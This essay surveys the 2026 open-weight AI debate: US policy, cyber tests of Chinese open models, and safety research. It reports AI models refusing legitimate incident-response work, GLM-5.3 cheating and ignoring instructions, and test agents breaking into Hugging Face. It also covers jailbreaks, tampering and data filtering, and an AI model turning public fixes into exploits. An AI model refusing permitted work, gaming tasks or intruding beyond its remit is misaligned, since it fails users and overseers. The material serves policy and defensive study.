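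The comparison with Huawei is weakest here, because a network operator depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it if Alibaba disappears. The chairmen's argument that ordinary tests may miss some behaviour is better, and their worry about future versions is reasonable. A company that has built its products around a Chinese model may want the next version, which the developer could charge for or keep closed.

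*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to have companies keep a record of the AI components in their products. They object to Chinese control of open models rather than to openness itself, and they want a national effort to build American open-weight models because they found that no American developer offered a comparable mix of price, performance and flexibility.

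The chairmen also repeat a point that safety researchers have made since Llama 2, that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from published weights. Their restrictions would not prevent this because, as Amodei had argued in July, a foreign criminal can download a model without a federal contract. An American open-weight replacement would have the same weakness.

### Who wants restrictions

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of the developers on the Entity List over distillation. In November the administration was discussing the milder step of making American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would have embarrassed not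 only start-ups but also established companies such as Thomson Reuters, which uses a retrained version of Qwen. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Officials went further on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies getting around export controls by renting American chips abroad. Overseas data centres that serve such companies must now identify their users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rules were close to what Amodei had asked for, and they affect Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights.

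The main proposals would limit different models:

| Who | What they propose | Open models it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| House committee chairmen | Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Chinese ones, for some users |
| Administration officials | Possible sanctions for distillation and disclosure by American users | Chinese ones |
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models | Potentially any that fail |
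| Just Security | Tests as a condition of access to the American market | Any that fail |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Release in tiers, according to demonstrated safety | Advanced ones with credible threats of misuse |
| Scott Alexander | No action for now | None |

None of them proposes to forbid open weights as such. The restrictions with the most support in Washington are based on a model's country of origin, and their supporters often also want more American open models. The proposals motivated by safety concerns would apply to models from every country, but only above a level of danger that their supporters have not yet defined. Open-source advocates have reason to fear both, because either could end a company's access to Kimi K3.

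Congress may also restrict open models without meaning to. In the summer, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for AI Safety describes as requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" certain AI systems. Unless Lieu and Moran limit this duty to copies the developer controls, as Scott Wiener eventually did in SB 1047, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a model the act covers.

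China's government has more power over the strongest open models than any of these people do, because the models' developers are in China. Xi's speech committed the country to openness, but the House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Interconnects expects Chinese officials to intervene if they find that a model poses a serious risk, and infers from the release of Kimi K3 that they have not yet found such a risk.

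## Cyberattacks as a test of both arguments

The signatories of the July letter expected open models to help defenders keep up with attackers. Dario Amodei thought it at least as likely that powerful models would help attackers more. Computer security is the easiest field in which to test these predictions, because attackers and defenders already use AI and researchers can count the flaws a model finds. The field also faced a real emergency in 2026.

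### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to an OpenAI technical report. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, Fortune (2026) reports. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

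Hugging Face published that account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It could not tell whether the attacker had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or was running an open model. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July.

The attacking models were closed, so the intrusion does not support the claim that openness helps attackers, but it does weaken the assumption that keeping the weights private is enough to contain a model.

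The investigation afterwards gave open-model advocates their best example. The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted AI agents to use it to work out what had happened and which credentials were affected. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which according to Fortune had "refused a large part of that work".

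Other defenders have had the same problem. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's requests for security help, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

GLM-5.2 did the work Hugging Face needed, and it ran on the company's own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company. A closed developer can also offer a model that does this work to customers it trusts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable cyber models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a company has to register before it needs the help, and it would still be sending sensitive data to the developer. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines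 before an attack, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

That is a sensible reading of the episode. GLM-5.2 was no better than Claude at telling an investigator from an attacker, and would presumably have helped either one. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but in an emergency it had good reason to use whichever model worked.

### How far open models lag

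How long defenders have to prepare for a dangerous open model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the lag in cyber ability in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. A technically minded person with little knowledge of security could do eighteen of them, and eight normally required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. On average, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier.

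In the second, longer test, a model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines and complete a 32-step attack, which the institute thought would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders, so a model that succeeds there might well fail against a well-run company.

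The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 separately. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reports a result close to the British one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later used an index of cyber ability to estimate how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

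| Tester | Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | Best models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

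In 2025 the British institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed but not closed. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot released the weights (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). According to Aspen Digital, they placed K3 above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest closed models. The timing shows that governments can test an open model while its developer still controls it.

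In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on its own. AISI counted it among the largest jumps in ability it had seen. At the estimated lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November, which gave defenders a rough deadline. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

Those months don't help a small software project that has no access to the best closed models, and a defender who does have access must still write a fix and get users to install it. Low prices also help both a small company's security team and a criminal with little money. At list prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

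### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai also worked on a risk framework for open models. It gave selected security partners the model first and held back the weights for two weeks, then published all 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence.

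GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, slightly ahead of the 83.8 per cent that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5. Given six hours, it completed 130 attack-building tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so on these figures GLM-5.3 was relatively more useful for defence than for attack.

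Anthropic drew a more alarming conclusion on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14 per cent). The difference could easily be chance. Simple methods of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, and acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

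The first comparison matters more. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because a determined attacker could have removed even refusals as firm as Claude's by fine-tuning the model. Better safeguards would mostly have stopped less determined attackers and people using the model through Z.ai's own service.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai, whose models are cheaper, and the report presents Anthropic's own policy of limited release as the responsible alternative. Lawfare also repeats an unnamed source's claim to Axios that every few months, leading AI laboratories or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. Anthropic denies ever wanting a ban. On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, which would run on the chips his company sells.

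Testers who don't share Anthropic's stake in the findings support much of what it reported about GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. In October, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for any openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Barry's figure of six to seven months fits less well, because it would place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Most likely GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at some tasks and falls short of it overall, so headlines that called it "Mythos-class" were only partly right.

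Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This matters to defenders who follow Hugging Face's advice, since nobody else supervises a model running on their own machines.

### Whether the attacks came

The best-known reply to Anthropic came from Nathan Lambert, the publisher of Interconnects. On 6 October he pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He took this as support for his view that an open release of Mythos would have been "fine". He wrote that people who warned about open models had made a falsifiable prediction, and that it looked as though it would turn out to be wrong.

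Security specialists gave the name "Black October" to the rush of critical flaws then disclosed in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a long, expensive overhaul of how companies maintain software. He still expects existing trouble to accelerate, not a sudden change in kind. He also quoted predictions he had argued against. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", while Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Lambert now finds Mowshowitz's prediction closer to the truth.

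Black October is poor evidence for either side. Flaws are disclosed after somebody finds and reports them, so a rush of disclosures may mean that defenders are working faster. Attackers may be working faster too, and it is impossible to tell from the number of disclosures which models anyone used.

Lambert's argument from the absence of attacks has a similar problem, because serious attacks using open models could occur without anyone being able to identify the model used. Hugging Face had thousands of logged events and still could not identify the model that attacked it. It found out because OpenAI checked its own records of what its models had done. If the attacker had run GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, no company would have had such records. Lambert's evidence does count against the most dramatic predictions, since a collapse of public infrastructure would have been hard to miss.

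Other security writers were less patient. In the summer, Saxe worried in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models would let criminals search for unknown flaws with no provider watching and run long scams with little human effort. But he thought it was a mistake to focus on keeping the best models from attackers. Lawfare interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer restrict such abilities to well-meaning people.

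### Project Glasswing and the people who fix the bugs

Anthropic had responded to this problem with Project Glasswing. From April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Fasano and colleagues say that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic can end a participant's access if something goes wrong. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

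In August, Z.ai argued instead that open-source developers and small teams should have such tools themselves, without depending on a company to choose who gets them. It had used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in 269 software projects, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it found 2,436, of which 1,097 were medium or high severity. They included flaws in operating systems and browser engines. These totals don't measure how much safer anyone became, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

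Much of that work falls to open-source maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a project's code. A programme like Glasswing can offer maintainers outside it, at most, reports of flaws that others found with a tool the maintainers can't use. These reports can be very valuable, but a maintainer still has to check each one, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and publish a new version. The tool can find thousands of flaws, but it doesn't increase the number of maintainers. Giving maintainers the weights would let them search their own code before releasing it, but they would have just as many repairs to make.

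Both companies thought defenders should get a model before anyone else. Z.ai ran a smaller version of Glasswing for two weeks before it published GLM-5.3. The companies disagreed about how long the head start should last and whether everyone should get the model afterward.

### Many eyes and the patch gap

Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," but having many people read a program's code makes it safer only if somebody can fix the bugs they find.

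Outside scrutiny can reveal what is wrong with a model without making anyone safer from it. Several groups established that GLM-5.3 helps attackers, and its open weights made their work easier, but their finding did not lead to a fix. Nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to attack without also removing much of its ability to defend, and attackers would keep the original version even if someone did.

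The maxim works better for the software that models examine. Some of the flaws Z.ai reported were about 40 years old, so human readers had missed them for decades. Cheap AI gives every project the close attention that people gave only a few. But attackers can use the same model to read the same code, and one experiment suggests that they can also exploit the fact that repairs are made in public.

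Open-source developers usually work in public, so a security fix is visible in the code before users receive it. The time between the two is called the patch gap. In the past, only skilled attackers could work out the original flaw from a fix and attack people who still had it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for Mozilla's browser, Firefox. They gave it only what was public when each version came out and let it work for up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting the attacker's page would have been enough to expose files on a Firefox user's computer.

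Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues also spent more than $100,000 building a realistic test environment and running earlier experiments. They told the model that the task was a security exercise, and no provider refused. They spent about as much trying to attack Google's Chrome and failed, though they don't think this shows that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a stronger model.

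Firefox now ships an update every week. Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix on the first day of a cycle and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw. The attacker then has five days before the update goes out, and longer against anyone slow to install it. A volunteer project would need about $52,000 a year to spend the same $1,000 examining every weekly release. An attacker has to pay only for the weeks that look promising, and can use one success against many people.

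Ament and colleagues recommend that open-source developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release, which would make development slightly less open. Mozilla had signed the July letter, and three months later an open model broke into its browser in a laboratory experiment. The experiment also helped Mozilla, because the attacks on the latest versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

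### Which side gains

Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, and the evidence from 2026 does not justify one. Controlled tests clearly show that open models can now carry out attacks that recently required experts, but not how many people have used them for this. The evidence on defence consists of one well-documented emergency, in which an open model did work that closed models refused, and a large number of discovered flaws, though nobody has counted how many were fixed.

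The answer probably also changes with time. Software contains a limited number of serious flaws at any moment. When a much better tool for finding them appears, attackers and defenders both have many to find, and attackers can exploit any that defenders have not yet fixed. Later, if developers use the same tool to check new code before releasing it, fewer flaws remain and defenders may gain the advantage. Lambert expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to climb steeply and take a long time to level off. If this account is right, publishing a model does the most harm early in the climb, and giving defenders a head start is more useful than restricting the model permanently. The account does not hold for equipment that nobody updates, such as old routers and hospital machines, because its flaws remain.

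Computer security is also a favourable case for openness, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can protect people from a new virus. Finding that open models help defenders more than attackers in this field will therefore be only weak evidence about biology. But if the models help attackers more, advocates of open weights will find it much harder to argue that open models are safe in biology.

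## Joint work on safer open models

Biology is also where open-source developers and safety researchers have worked together most closely. In 2025 EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers trying to copy GPT-3, worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and researchers at the University of Oxford to test whether a developer could publish a model that had never learned the dangerous parts of biology. If so, EleutherAI could keep publishing weights, and the institute would have a safeguard that still worked after the weights were published.

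### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests has usually already learned about pathogens, and refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights. That is why Palisade Research could remove Llama 2's refusals for less than $200. A developer can instead filter hazardous documents out of the data before training. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and effort than making it willing to answer.

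In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage filter for training data. First, a language model listed telltale terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Any training document with at least two of these terms then went to a small classifier, which separated risky texts from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. For the main phase of training, the group skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed terms. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents, many of them harmless.

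The group then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. It tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the group removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

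The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to their weights, while attackers had usually broken earlier safeguards within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid a rival method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

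The protection failed when the researchers included the summary of a relevant scientific paper with the question. A filtered model could then answer questions about the paper nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find such a paper with a search tool could read it without the model. That is true of a biologist, but a novice might need the model to explain the paper.

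Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere, but needs precise facts found in few documents to help with a pathogen. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

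The models in the experiment were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the group had not trained them to hold conversations. In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's margin over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful capabilities, and preserved its useful abilities. The filtering helped, but it left the model with much of its harmful knowledge.

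### OpenAI's attack on its own model

That August, OpenAI also had to decide whether gpt-oss was safe to publish. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what someone could do with the model after modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger version. They assumed the attacker had expert engineers, specialised data and more than $1 million worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

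The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. Then they made one version as good as they could at biology by training it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the other open models, but often only slightly. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.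 According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

Wallace and colleagues did not try to make the other open models more dangerous, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. They may also have understated what an attacker could do, since an attacker with more biological text could put back material that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a subject from half the documents.

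METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the model. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally beforehand. It did not disclose them, so outsiders could examine only the test itself.

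The review also left out the plausible case in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for honest purposes and publishes the result, which somebody with far less money then misuses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. They expect that developers will need new safeguards to keep publishing safely, such as ways to prevent people from retraining a model for particular tasks.

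### Knowledge in a removable module

One difficulty with filtering is that a vaccine researcher needs much of the knowledge that a developer wants to keep from a terrorist. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives virology as an example. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method that the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The developer adds small modules to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but training sometimes adjusts only the module. Most of the virology knowledge therefore collects in the module,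 and the developer can remove it by deleting the module.

The researchers first tried this on children's stories, using a tiny model with removable modules for four topics, such as aliens. When they deleted a module, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never seen stories on that topic. They then trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore by fine-tuning. Because the developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, one training run gives sixteen possible versions.

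The method may also work better when labels are incomplete. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, an ordinary filter let the unlabelled dangerous texts through. The modular model still learned much of their content in the appropriate module, so deleting that module removed more of it than filtering did.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights. Compared with a full model of the same size, larger models lost more when a module was removed, but they still knew more about the removed subject than the smaller ones did. A developer could therefore follow the method correctly and still find that each larger model was more dangerous. The researchers had not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into a chatbot, and Anthropic had not used the method in its products.

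Anthropic called the research promising in its July statement on open weights. A developer could publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to laboratories it had vetted. This would make some releases safer, but the developer would still decide who gets the complete model, the power many open-source advocates object to.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, in five groups. The collaboration included people from organizations that disagreed about SB 1047, among them Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which objected to the bill, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored it. Researchers from universities and the AI Security Institute also took part.

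The questions about training data include whether filtering can work in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, and whether a model could infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. The second group concerns training that makes safeguards harder to remove. Inventors of such methods often report that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but outside testers have typically broken them within several hundred steps.

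The third group of tasks concerns better testing. Most researchers test only whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, although people can also weaken them by merging two models or deleting some of the weights. The fourth concerns staged release. A developer might keep part of a model on its own servers at first, but nobody knows how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. The last concerns tracing models after release. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights which model a variant came from, but doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

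Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation for ten of the most popular open language models of 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model, and none reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some may have used these methods without reporting them, but private companies have little incentive to develop safeguards that benefit everyone and that attackers may still defeat. Some developers also impose legal terms that obstruct researchers who test their models in good faith. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to share safety methods and test results as well as weights.

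### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

One of the ten was Z.ai's GLM-4.5, whose documentation mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard. In 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for managing the risks of the most capable open models. Tse and colleagues adapted it from an earlier framework, which often assumed that a developer could monitor users and withdraw a model. The six stages change as follows once a model's weights are public.

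| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Developers can no longer see misuse or make users keep labels on AI-generated content |
| Risk thresholds | A developer should treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level than in a closed model |
| Risk analysis | Testers ask what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights |
| Risk evaluation | Developers judge whether safeguards would survive retraining before they choose how to release |
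| Risk mitigation | Developers do more before release, and hosting sites do more afterwards |
| Risk governance | People who adapt, host or deploy the model share responsibility |

Tse and colleagues set thresholds by weighing three sources of danger (where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do) against society's ability to cope. A country whose DNA suppliers screen their orders can tolerate a more capable biology model than one whose suppliers don't. This is a problem for open weights, because a release reaches both countries at once. They also don't specify how much lower the thresholds for open models should be.

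The evaluation stage sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, but they should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but staging did not strengthen the model's safeguards, which Anthropic found easy to get around.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks for lack of evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. If a published model tended to escape control, its developer could not withdraw it, and its users might supervise it less carefully than a laboratory would. The framework still includes the warning signs for loss of control from the earlier framework. It also asks developers to disclose whether they monitor a model's reasoning,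 which might contain plans for harm even when the model's answers are acceptable.

### Shared institutions and tools

Mozilla and Columbia University have brought the two groups together in a series of meetings that grew out of Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness and safety. At first, most participants came from the open-source side. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) was written mainly by people from organisations such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Meta and the Open Source Initiative. A second meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, dealt with safety and drew more than 45 people, including staff from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind. Its conclusions contributed to the French government's AI summit the following February.

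François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, set out the resulting research agenda. They wanted better content filters, safeguards for AI agents, tests in more languages, and more influence for the communities that AI harms. They argued that safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model itself. This is useful advice for a hospital that wants to use an open model responsibly, but an attacker can switch those safeguards off. According to Casper and colleagues, the agenda covers filtering training data and tamper-resistant training, but not tests of tampering, staged release or the tracing of models. The participants worried about a wider range of harms than most safety researchers do, but were less worried than those researchers about deliberate attacks on the weights.

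Practical research has probably done more than meetings to bring the groups together. *Deep Ignorance* used EleutherAI's free software for running standard tests and a public set of biology questions that the Center for AI Safety helped create. It also released its models so that others could compare the inner workings of a model that knows a subject with those of one that doesn't, which safety researchers can't do through an ordinary API. François and colleagues cite another example, Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google published for examining the inside of its open Gemma models.

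Attackers can use these resources too. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous, its training data included the same public biology questions. The questions' creators had anticipated some of this and require people to register before downloading the accompanying documents.

Both groups also fear concentrated power. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work mainly on catastrophic risk, acknowledge that keeping some models closed could give their owners a great deal of power. Tse and colleagues count spreading power among the main benefits of open weights. Anthropic's remedy is to keep chips from authoritarian governments, which would do little to reassure people who fear Anthropic more than those governments.

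### Whether publishing the recipe undoes the protection

A developer that filters training data can still be very open, because it can publish all the text it kept. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had discarded. This gives less protection than it seems to, because most of those documents came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. An attacker could run the published code on DCLM and keep the documents it rejects.

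The attacker would then need to train on the rejected documents. The group discarded 8 per cent of the documents from a 500-billion-token dataset. If these were of average length, they contain about 42 billion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as the group used in its longest attack. That attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so training on all the rejected documents at the same speed would take roughly 100 days, or two days on a hundred chips. The attacker in OpenAI's study could easily afford that. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this attack, so its effect is uncertain, but OpenAI acknowledged that restoring filtered documents might make gpt-oss more dangerous.

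O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a strong barrier, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good data. The biology documents they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise. But a single attacker who gets the data and retrains the model can post it for everyone else. Keeping the filter secret would slow such an attacker, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the filter works or removes too much useful biology.

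### Whether any method works for the strongest models

Safety researchers also have reason to doubt that filtering will work as well on larger models. A more capable model may need fewer examples to learn a subject, and may be better at combining harmless facts or using papers it finds online. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing the safeguards from a larger model increases its dangerous abilities more than removing them from a smaller one. They also report that fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a trained model forget. Success with a model of 6.9 billion weights is therefore weak evidence about one the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many, though neither finding shows that filtering will fail on a large model.

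The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's parliament that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

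Open-source advocates object to making release depend on that kind of assurance. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models. If every developer followed that rule, open models would always be second best, and businesses and public agencies would have to rent the best AI from a few companies, which the article calls "digital feudalism". The article accepts a requirement for outside testing before release, but argues that governments should allow publication unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way.

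Anthropic also wants testing before release, so the two sides could agree on much of the procedure. They would still disagree about a model whose tests were inconclusive. AI Frontiers would let the developer publish the model, while many safety researchers would want the developer to wait because it could not correct a mistake after release. If Krueger is right about the limits of testing, tests of the most capable models will often be inconclusive.
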